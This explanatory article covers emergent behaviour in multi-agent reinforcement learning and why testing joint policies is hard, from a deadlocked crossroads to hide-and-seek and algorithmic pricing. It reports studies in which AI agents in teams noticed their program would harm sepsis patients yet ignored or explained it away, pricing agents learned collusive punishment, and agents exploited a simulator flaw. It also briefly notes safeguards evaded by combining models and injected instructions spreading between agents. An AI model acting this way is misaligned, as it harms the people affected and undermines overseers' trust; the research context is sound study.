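# Emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the limits of testing joint policies

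## What are joint policies, emergent behaviour and exhaustive tests?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. The agents may be cars, warehouse robots, trading programs or players in a video game. In the single-agent case, the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

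Policies that work well individually can fail when several agents act together, and testing the group takes much more work than testing each policy separately.

### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

The standard model for one agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. It has to treat any other agent as a fixed part of the environment. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced a more general model to machine learning. In a Markov game, each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on the current state and on one action from every agent. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (UoE Agents) traces the model to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, and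 game theorists mostly still call it a stochastic game.

The joint state is the situation of all agents and their environment at one moment. The joint action is the combination of actions that all agents take in one step. The joint policy is the list of policies, one for each agent, that together determine how the group acts. An episode is one run of the group from a starting state to an end.

In most real groups no agent sees the whole joint state. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is the standard model of a team whose members share a reward but see different things. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from the parts of a Markov game with a single reward function for the whole team, and adds a set of possible observations for each agent, a function that gives the probability of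 each combination of observations, and a horizon, the number of steps until the episode ends. Agent i's policy πᵢ maps its history hᵢ, meaning what it has itself observed and done so far, to an action. The joint policy is then

π(h₁, …, hₙ) = (π₁(h₁), …, πₙ(hₙ)).

Agent 1's action depends only on h₁. If agent 2 has seen something important, agent 1 can react to it only after some trace of it appears in agent 1's own observations.

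### Four cars at a crossroads

A crossroads is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose traffic keeps to the right, and all the cars arrive at the same moment and want to go straight on. Each gives way to the car on its right, which is an ordinary traffic rule. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, teaches it for two vehicles that reach an intersection together, and Denning's *Who Has the Right of Way?* sets out the North Carolina statute that imposes it at intersections without signs or lights.

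The crossroads can be modelled as a Dec-POMDP with four agents. The joint state is the set of arms (north, east, south, west) on which a car is waiting. Each car observes only whether the arm to its right is occupied, and it has two actions, go and wait. Its policy is to wait if that arm is occupied and go if it is empty. The arm to the right is east for a car on the south arm, north for one on the east arm, west for one on the north arm, and south for one on the west arm.

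A lone car sees an empty arm on its right and goes. If two cars are on neighbouring arms, the one with the other on its right waits one step while the other crosses. Two cars on opposite arms each see an empty arm on their right, so both go and pass each other. With three cars, say south, east and north, the north car has no car on its right and goes first, followed by the east car and then the south car. No cars crash in any of these cases, because two cars on neighbouring arms never move in the same step.

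When there is a car on every arm, each car detects an occupied arm and waits. This leaves the joint state unchanged, and the rule involves no memory or chance, so the cars wait for ever. Of the fifteen ways to have at least one car at the junction, this is the only one that never clears, while the others clear within three steps.

A tester who tried each car alone, then every pair and every trio, would find nothing wrong. The failure occurs only when all four cars are present, each waiting for the next in a ring.

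### When is a property of the group emergent?

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a definition that fits this case closely. They take a specification F, a yes-or-no condition that holds if everything the system does complies with it. A property of the system is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ),

that is, when the verdict on the joint policy differs from the verdict obtained by checking each policy singly and requiring all of them to pass. Let F be "every car that arrives gets across". Each car passes alone, so the right-hand side is true. The four together fail, so the left-hand side is false, and the blocked junction is emergent. Roughly, then, emergent behaviour is a property of the group's behaviour that no agent's policy shows when someone runs or checks it alone.

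The inequality works in both directions, so it also counts as emergence when two robots together shift a crate that neither can shift alone. A second definition in the same paper covers only failures, where the agents satisfy their local specifications but the system violates the true global one. At the crossroads, the local specification is "never enter while the arm to your right is occupied, otherwise go", and all four cars obey it while they block the road. Altmann and colleagues trace such failures to the way a designer splits a global aim into separate aims for each agent, and they illustrate this with pairs of agents in small gridworlds.

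An older and more widely used scheme sorts emergence by how it arises. *Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005) distinguishes four types, mainly by the feedback between the group and its members.

| Type | Feedback | Predictability | Fromm's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None from the group back to its members | Predictable | The function of a clock, the pressure of a gas |
| II, weak | From the group back to its members, either damping or amplifying | In principle, though not in every detail | Flocks, foraging ants, market bubbles |
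| III, multiple | Damping and amplifying together, with learning and adaptation | Often chaotic or not predictable | Leopard spots, real stock markets |
| IV, strong | Between whole evolutionary systems | Not even in principle | Life, culture |

Altmann and colleagues place multi-agent systems mostly in types II and III. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) reach a similar result in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, ruling out type I for intelligent agents and finding no example of type IV.

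The crossroads is hard to classify. Each car reacts only to its neighbour, and Fromm puts this sort of peer-to-peer feedback, as in a chain reaction, under a variant of type I. But *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) defines the types with equations and limits type I to systems in which no agent's motion depends on the others, which makes the four cars type II. Two careful versions of one taxonomy therefore disagree about a system with two actions and a one-line rule. This is a reason to prefer the inequality for testing, since someone who has the policies and the specification can evaluate it.

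### Does "emergent" only mean "unforeseen"?

A sceptic may object that "emergent" describes the observers rather than the system. Current usage often lends support to this objection. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, moves within two sentences from outcomes that go wrong "even when each individual agent behaves as intended" to behaviour that no agent intended or foresaw, which is a different thing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes the critical evaluation of claims about emergence among its learning aims.

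Vega and Nowzari argue that two observers of the same system at the same moment can disagree about whether its behaviour is emergent, because they bring different knowledge to it. In their example, six dots move steadily round a circle. The dots could be points on one rigid turning object, or separate things that the same outside force carries round. They could also be robots, each with a one-bit sensor, that turn one way when they see another robot and the other way when they do not, or robots running a controller that somebody designed to produce circles. The visible paths are identical in all four cases, but the classification ranges from no emergence to weak emergence.

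Part of this objection fails under the formal definition. Vega and Nowzari's observer sees only trajectories, but a tester of trained policies usually has the policies themselves and can run them separately as well as together. Once the specification and the test conditions are settled, the two verdicts do not depend on who computes them or whether the result surprises anyone. The blocked crossroads is emergent even though anyone can predict it on paper. Conversely, a robot with a fault that nobody expected, and that appears whether or not other robots are present, fails both alone and in the group. The verdicts agree, so the fault is surprising but not emergent.

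The relevant notion of emergence is Mark Bedau's weak emergence, which Fromm summarises as a property that one can derive from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulating them. If a group's behaviour is emergent in this sense, a tester has to run the group to find out what it does. The philosopher C. D. Broad used a stricter definition in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he required that nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. Nothing in a computer simulation meets that standard, since the program and its random numbers determine everything that happens.

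The definition still leaves much to the tester's judgement, including what "alone" means. A policy in a Markov game has no score of its own because, as UoE Agents point out, its returns usually depend on what the other agents do. Checking one car "alone" above meant leaving the other three arms empty. If the tester instead fills them with parked cars that never move, each car waits forever in its solo test, the right-hand side of the inequality is also false, and the block at the crossroads no longer counts as emergent. The second wording works better here because a tester can check whether a car obeys the local rule from its own observations and actions. However, that wording requires the true global specification, which Altmann and colleagues concede designers may not have.

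The boundary between agents is also a choice. UoE Agents describe a power plant with 1,000 control variables, which an engineer could assign to a single controller or divide among any number of agents. With one agent, the two sides of the inequality are identical, so no behaviour can be emergent. Emergent behaviour becomes possible if the same plant is divided among ten agents.

Some joint effects are plain sums. Four robots that each draw 5 amps will blow a 16-amp fuse, but any three of them will not. The nineteenth-century philosopher George Henry Lewes would have called this a "resultant", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with his emergent effects. Many later accounts also require an emergent whole to be more than an aggregate. The inequality does not distinguish resultants from emergent effects, but this is hardly a defect for testing, since the fuse still blows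 and no test of a single robot would have shown it.

A more serious limit is that a yes-or-no verdict exists only for conditions that somebody has written down. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes the patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, as emergence "inside a closed specification", and argues that most multi-agent AI research has inherited this logic. If every car at a junction always got across but the northern car always waited longest, "every car gets across" would hold for each car and for the group, so the definition would not help find the unfairness.

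### Exhaustive tests, coverage and oracles

An exhaustive test runs or checks every case in a stated set. Coverage is the share of that set that the tests have reached. The crossroads has fifteen starting states. A tester who tries every state with one, two or three cars reaches fourteen of them, a coverage of 93 per cent, and sees no failure. The only failure occurs in the remaining state, which has four cars.

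A test is exhaustive only for a stated set of cases. Running all fifteen states is exhaustive for cars that go straight on. If one of two opposite cars turns left, both still see an empty arm to their right, so both enter and collide. NHTSA has a separate rule for this case, under which the car going straight goes first. A claim of exhaustive testing therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test covered starting states, reachable joint states, or all possible joint policies, a space that Amato calls enormous.

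A test also needs an oracle, the criterion that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. If the oracle at the crossroads is "no collision", all fifteen straight-on cases pass, including the one in which no car ever moves again. "Every car gets across" is a better oracle, but a tester can't watch an episode forever to confirm that a car never crosses. In this example the tester doesn't have to, because the cars follow a fixed rule without memory or chance, so a joint state that repeats will keep repeating. For neural networks that remember their histories, testers usually set a time limit instead, which may not distinguish a slow group from a blocked one.

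Randomness makes it even harder to decide whether a policy passes a test. Littman showed that in some games the best policy has to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors, where a clever opponent can beat any predictable player. A random policy may pass in one episode and fail in the next from the same starting state.

The oracle checks one episode at a time, whereas Altmann and colleagues' F covers everything the system does. So F(π) is true only if every episode the joint policy can produce passes the oracle. One failing episode shows that F(π) is false, but showing that it is true by testing alone requires an exhaustive test.

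### What is the test about?

The discussion so far has covered one frozen joint policy, in which four known cars each follow a known rule that does not change. Such a group can be hard to test because there are so many situations, but testers know exactly what they are testing, and today's results will still hold tomorrow if the environment stays the same.

Testing a policy whose partners are not yet known is a different task. For example, a rule-following car might meet three strangers at the full crossroads. If exactly one stranger ignores the rule and drives off, the ring breaks and everybody gets across. If two strangers on neighbouring arms both drive off, they collide. The rule-following car behaves the same way in both cases, so any verdict on its policy has to specify which partners it applies to.

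Littman's 1994 experiments with two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid show how much a policy's results can depend on its opponent. One policy, which had learned by playing against an opponent that moved at random, won 99.4 per cent of its completed games against a random opponent but only 26.1 per cent against an opponent that Littman had programmed by hand. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy won no games against that challenger. Another policy, which had learned with an algorithm designed for the worst case, won 99.3 per cent against the random opponent, so a tester using only that opponent could not have distinguished the two policies. Against its own challenger, the second policy still won 37.5 per cent.

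The third target is a group that goes on learning after the test. Suppose the four drivers each learn to set off after ten seconds, regardless of what is on their right. A tester the week before would have found that the junction blocks but never has a crash. Now all four pull out at the same moment. The old result was correct, but it described a joint policy that no longer exists. To predict how the group will behave next week, a tester would have to examine the learning rule and the experience the drivers will learn from, as well as their current policies.

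## How can agents that work alone fail when put together?

A group of agents can fail even when each agent does well alone, training has ended and every policy is fixed. A designer may have split the group's goal into local goals that do not add up to it. Agents may take one another's outputs as inputs, so a small effect grows with each round. Or each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody checks the whole.

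### Local goals that do not add up

Altmann and colleagues say that errors come both from splitting the global aim into separate aims and from training policies that only roughly achieve those separate aims. Their two gridworlds show how much can go wrong from the splitting alone.

In both worlds, two agents move up, down, left or right on a grid. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target. The group's aim is to collect the targets in as few steps as possible. Some agents were planners, which computed a short route from a map that left out the other agent. Others were trained by reinforcement learning and observed only their own coordinates and those of the nearest target. The researchers prepared each agent separately and then ran two together, as a factory might do with robots from different vendors.

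In the first world, five coins lie along a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins. If it heads for the bottom-right coin, the right agent gets there first because it is four steps closer. The left agent then heads for the next coin, and the right agent again arrives first. This repeats until the right agent has collected all five coins, in 20 steps, and the left agent has collected none.

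In the second world, each agent has to reach a target in the other agent's room, and a single doorway connects the two rooms. The agents start equally far from the door, so they arrive at the same moment. Neither can pass, and they stand there until the run ends after 30 steps.

The planners learn nothing and fail in the same way, so poor learning does not explain this. Altmann and colleagues blame the specification, which ignores the interaction between the agents. In the two-room world, though, the reward does reflect the failure, because an agent that never gets through loses points for 30 steps and ends with −30. But an agent that trains alone never meets a blocked door, so it has no chance to learn from that penalty.

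The researchers repaired the planners in the coin world by setting the reward for each step to −0.55 − 0.05y, where y is the agent's vertical coordinate. This breaks the tie and sends the left agent to the top coin, after which it collects two coins and the right agent three. For the learning agents, they changed the observation instead of the rewards. If the other agent stands on the path to a coin, the distance to that agent is now added to the length of the path. In the five-coin example this adds four steps, which makes the top coin the nearest. The researchers also generated 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins, and the problem appeared in 15 of them. Each repair cut the average number of steps by at least four.

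The doorway problem was harder to solve. For the planners, a curved cost surface made one agent walk round the middle of its room, and both agents reached their targets after 16.8 steps on average. For the learning agents, the researchers added an extra target in a corner for cases where both agents were equally far from their goals. This detour delayed one agent by two steps, so the two no longer met in the doorway, and the run took 13 steps. The detour had to be included in training, and only six of the ten training runs converged.

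Both doorway repairs require the designer to know in advance where the agents will meet. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that the extra distance in the coin repair takes effect too late if two paths to the same coin cross only just before it.

Each of these agents would pass a solo run, but a tester could have found the weakness without a second policy. A learning agent observes four numbers, none of which concerns the other agent, so it cannot give way to anyone. If the tester had left a dummy in the doorway, the agent would have pushed against it until time ran out.

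### Agents that react to one another's outputs

In April 2011, as The Register (2011) reported, two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price is b on one day, its price on the next day is

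b′ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.2684 b.

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day, and after n days it was 1.2684ⁿ times the starting price. Such a price grows without limit if the product is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 early on and a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, exactly eight rounds apart. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both rules had stayed in force, the price would have taken 51 more days to pass the old peak.

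Each pricing rule makes sense alone. One seller, profnath, wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guesses that the other did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if somebody ordered one. Against a rival who holds at $10, the first rule gives $9.98 every day and the second gives $12.71. Together, the rules push prices up without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1, so nobody could have predicted the explosion from one program. Since profnath's multiplier was 0.9983, any markup by the other seller above about 0.17 per cent would have been enough.

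A test of one program could have caught the missing upper limit. A tester only needed to enter a rival price of $1 million and see whether the program listed the book for $1.27 million.

Both programs followed fixed rules and learned nothing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that do not adapt as a dynamical system in which the actions and the state of the environment change while the strategies stay the same. A runaway loop can arise in such a system without any learning. If the policies are neural networks, the loop can also push their inputs far outside the range they were trained on.

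Errors can also accumulate without a loop. Hammond and colleagues had an older language model, GPT-3.5, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions about the original article the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite lost the same proportion, each lost about 6 per cent, and the model would still have answered about 90 per cent of the questions correctly after the first. A tester who checked a single rewrite against a pass mark of 90 per cent might therefore have missed the problem, though compounding the measured loss over eight rewrites would have revealed it.

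The causes of a failure are harder to identify in real markets. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while fast trading programs reacted to one another. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Unlike a pricing rule, a language-model agent can often recognise that a joint result is absurd, but in a team it may not act on this. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved the business goals better but followed ethical rules less well. In the transcripts, agents concentrated on narrow sub-problems and dropped constraints on the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed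 to correct the others.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

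The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even treating only 27 of the sick patients and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The study therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice. A second task, a news recommender, had a limit on misinformation and a competing target for views.

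With every model, the teams' programs were on average less safe than the single agent's. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

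If the specification required both goals, the single agent and the team would both fail, so this case would not count as emergence under the yes-or-no definition. Only a graded score would show the difference between the single agent and the team.

To explain the gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, seen that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often than agents working alone. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away, or said somebody else should deal with it. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

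Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points in a regression that controlled for the three behaviours. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well but the recommender result poorly. Even the sepsis evidence is limited, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but could only observe the behaviours.

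Several obvious remedies did little. Code review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety was also not enough. A group chat helped two of the models part of the way on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and close to it on the recommender task for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. These results are all from Claude models, and other families may behave differently.

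*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that studies of this kind do not show that each agent was faultless before joining a group. The objection is weaker against Srinivasan and colleagues, who only need the single agent to be a fair baseline.

### When each agent serves a different user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups in which each agent works for a different user and nobody is in charge, unlike a team run by one company, which can appoint a safety lead. They compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served all the users, in 77 scenarios across four environments.

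In one environment, agents working for researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30 per cent as a team whose agents could message one another, and 7 per cent as a team without messages. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent acted at least once in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. A solo test can't reveal this problem, because the agent has no others to wait for.

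Adding a team lead raised the score at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. But the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, so some of that advantage may come from the lead's clearer instruction.

A lead can also make things worse. In a second environment, four agents each try to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline, but there isn't enough testing capacity for all of them. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65 to 38 per cent of the best plan. When the researchers removed the lead and told the agents which fixes mattered most, the team reached 97 per cent, though in only five runs.

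Some other failures look like habits of the individual agent. In the clinic environment, agents try to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, which means moving a routine appointment and rebooking the person who had it. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team succeeded for 70 per cent of urgent patients and the coordinator for 85 per cent. For 80 per cent of the patients the team failed, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was not usually the reason. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

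The researchers then told every agent not to put urgent patients off with an alternative, to act on what other callers said, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. A tester could probably have found the habit of booking a later day by using one caller and a full calendar.

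The same goes for a fault in the fourth environment, where personal assistants put together a shared order or booking and one user has a special request. In at least 94 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request, but it had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs, because it often checked out before the message reached its context. A test with one agent and one scripted message in the middle of a task would be enough to expose this fault. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun and 47 per cent when only a lead agent could check out.

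### A wider classification of multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and whether the agents should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Examples include the sepsis teams and two drivers who have learned to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. In conflict, agents with different objectives reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. This definition is broad enough to include the two agents in the doorway, since each earns points only for its own target. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

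They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples are theirs.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole network | Facts disappeared as models rewrote news articles |
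| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful traits | Cooperation declined over generations of agents built on GPT-4 |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another enter runaway loops | The 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
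| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that its members lack | People got round safeguards by combining several safe models |
| Multi-agent security | Groups open up new kinds of attack | One image could spread hostile instructions through up to a million agents |

Hammond and colleagues note that the factors overlap. Selection pressures require a population that changes over time, but the other six factors can cause harm in a group of frozen policies.

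### Can single-agent results forecast the group's?

Mythos Preview scored 59 points lower as a team than as a single agent on one of Srinivasan and colleagues' tasks, and 3 points lower on the other. An operator could not have predicted the size of either drop from the model's single-agent results or from the drop on the other task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in a sandbox, in the configuration that its owner will deploy. The test should run over many rounds, because failures that arise from interaction often take time to build up.

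*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of grouping. Language-model agents worked in groups of nine, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all members of a group had the same number, and in the other they had different numbers. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed across the 24 groups.

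The agents' choices hardly differed whether or not the members of a group shared a number. With the Gemini model, 142 of 216 requests went to option A when they did, and 144 when they did not. Yet only one group with a shared number completed all eight jobs, compared with 13 groups with different numbers. Agents with the same number probably tend to make the same choice and crowd onto one option. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would have recorded almost the same results in both conditions.

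## What new behaviour appears when agents learn together?

The two booksellers' pricing programs caused trouble while following fixed rules. Agents that learn at the same time can also change their behaviour during training, sometimes long after it seems to have settled. Each agent adapts to what the others currently do, which changes the task the others face.

### A task that changes while the agent learns it

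Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, shows how this happens. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each step, the agent updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the weight of the new experience, and the discount factor δ sets how much future rewards count.

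If a Q-learning agent is alone and tries every action in every state often enough, the entries in its Q-table approach their correct values. With other agents present, the reward r and next state s′ also depend on what those agents do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment if their policies are frozen, but not if they are learning too. An entry that was correct a thousand steps ago may now be wrong because the other agents have changed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that there is no general guarantee that several Q-learning agents will converge.

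This instability can also help training. In self-play, agents learn by playing with or against copies of themselves, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) uses this to explain why the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by self-play, trained in days. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which also learned from records of games, took weeks or months. Each new strategy on one side sets a new problem for the other, so nobody has to design the tasks. Researchers call the resulting sequence of tasks an automatic curriculum, or autocurriculum.

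### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a hide-and-seek game run at OpenAI. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

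An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward. After that, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. No agent earns a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes before it appeared |
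|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before they build | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
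| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues say they expected ramp defence to be the last stage. This was reasonable, since box surfing appeared only after roughly 250 million more episodes, about twice as many as in all the training before ramp defence emerged. A tester who examined the agents at any point during that time would have seen hiders disable the ramps and seekers unable to get in.

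Box surfing exploits a flaw in the simulator. An agent can move itself even when it is not on the ground, so if it grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. The flaw existed from the first episode, but seekers had little use for it while they could still carry ramps to the shelter.

The agents' behaviour also depended on the scale of training. With the default batches of 64,000 short pieces of experience per update, they reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours. With batches of 32,000, they needed only slightly more episodes but took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, the runs never converged. Fewer stages also appeared when the researchers varied the arena less. A small-scale trial could therefore have missed behaviour that the full-scale run produced.

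The reward did not track these stages well. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues followed the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. They call the strategies emergent because the agents were not directly rewarded for them. This is a looser sense of the word than one that requires the verdict on the group to differ from the verdicts on its members.

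### Self-play with language models

Much recent work applies self-play to language models, often with one model setting problems for another. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two such systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a challenger learns to pose problems at the limit of what a solver can do. Both roles start from the same base model, and no human writes any tasks. In Self-Questioning Language Models, a 2025 method that *SPADE* (2026) summarises, the proposer earns a reward for problems that the solver solves only some of the time. This keeps the difficulty matched to the solver's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in a game.

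*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learn together, both starting from random settings. A generator writes small programs that output byte sequences, and a learner tries to predict each next byte. The generator's reward is highest for sequences at the edge of the learner's ability. Neither model trained on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of such data improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power.

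Other researchers have kept to competitive games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new two-player games to add to three existing ones. Before adding a game, they had a second model program it from the same description and checked that both versions gave the same results. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned from games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Playing against itself then raised the score to 64.9, so most of the gain came from imitating the larger model.

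Such training is hard to keep stable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats stability as the central finding of this line of work, and warns that long conversations between copies of a model tend to drift into the same patterns whatever the topic.

### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Self-play researchers want their agents to discover new strategies, but Calvano and colleagues studied a case where the discovery would harm the public. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices at the same time. Each firm uses a Q-learning program that chooses among 15 prices based only on the two firms' prices in the previous period. Its table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each state, 3,375 entries. The program's reward is the firm's profit in each period.

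The programs cannot communicate and start with no information about the market. At first they choose prices at random, and the probability of a random choice then shrinks steadily towards zero. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. Sessions typically lasted between 400,000 and several million periods.

To measure the outcome, the researchers compared the average profit per firm, π, with two benchmarks:

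Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ).

The competitive profit πᴺ is what each firm earns when both prices are best replies to each other in a single round. The monopoly profit πᴹ is what each earns when the firms maximise their combined profit. So Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across the learning settings tested, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main setting, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

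Calvano and colleagues then took the trained policies and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a price of about 1.54. Both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm that cut its price lost more in later profits than it gained at first.

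The researchers interpret this as punishment, which matters because economists count high prices as collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives firms a reason to keep prices up. Profits also fell when punishment was a weaker deterrent. Δ dropped to 16 per cent when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which gave future losses little weight in the programs' decisions.

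### Collusion or unfinished learning?

Critics suspect that the programs charge high prices because they never learned how to profit from undercutting. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) cites a comparison that supports them. Q-learning programs ended up with competitive prices if they learned after each round what every price would have earned, but with high prices if they learned only what their chosen price had earned. These programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished rivals for undercutting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), however, points out that programs cannot learn to collude while their rivals price at random, since a random rival does not punish undercutting. A program has to learn to collude later, when there is less exploration left to correct its mistakes.

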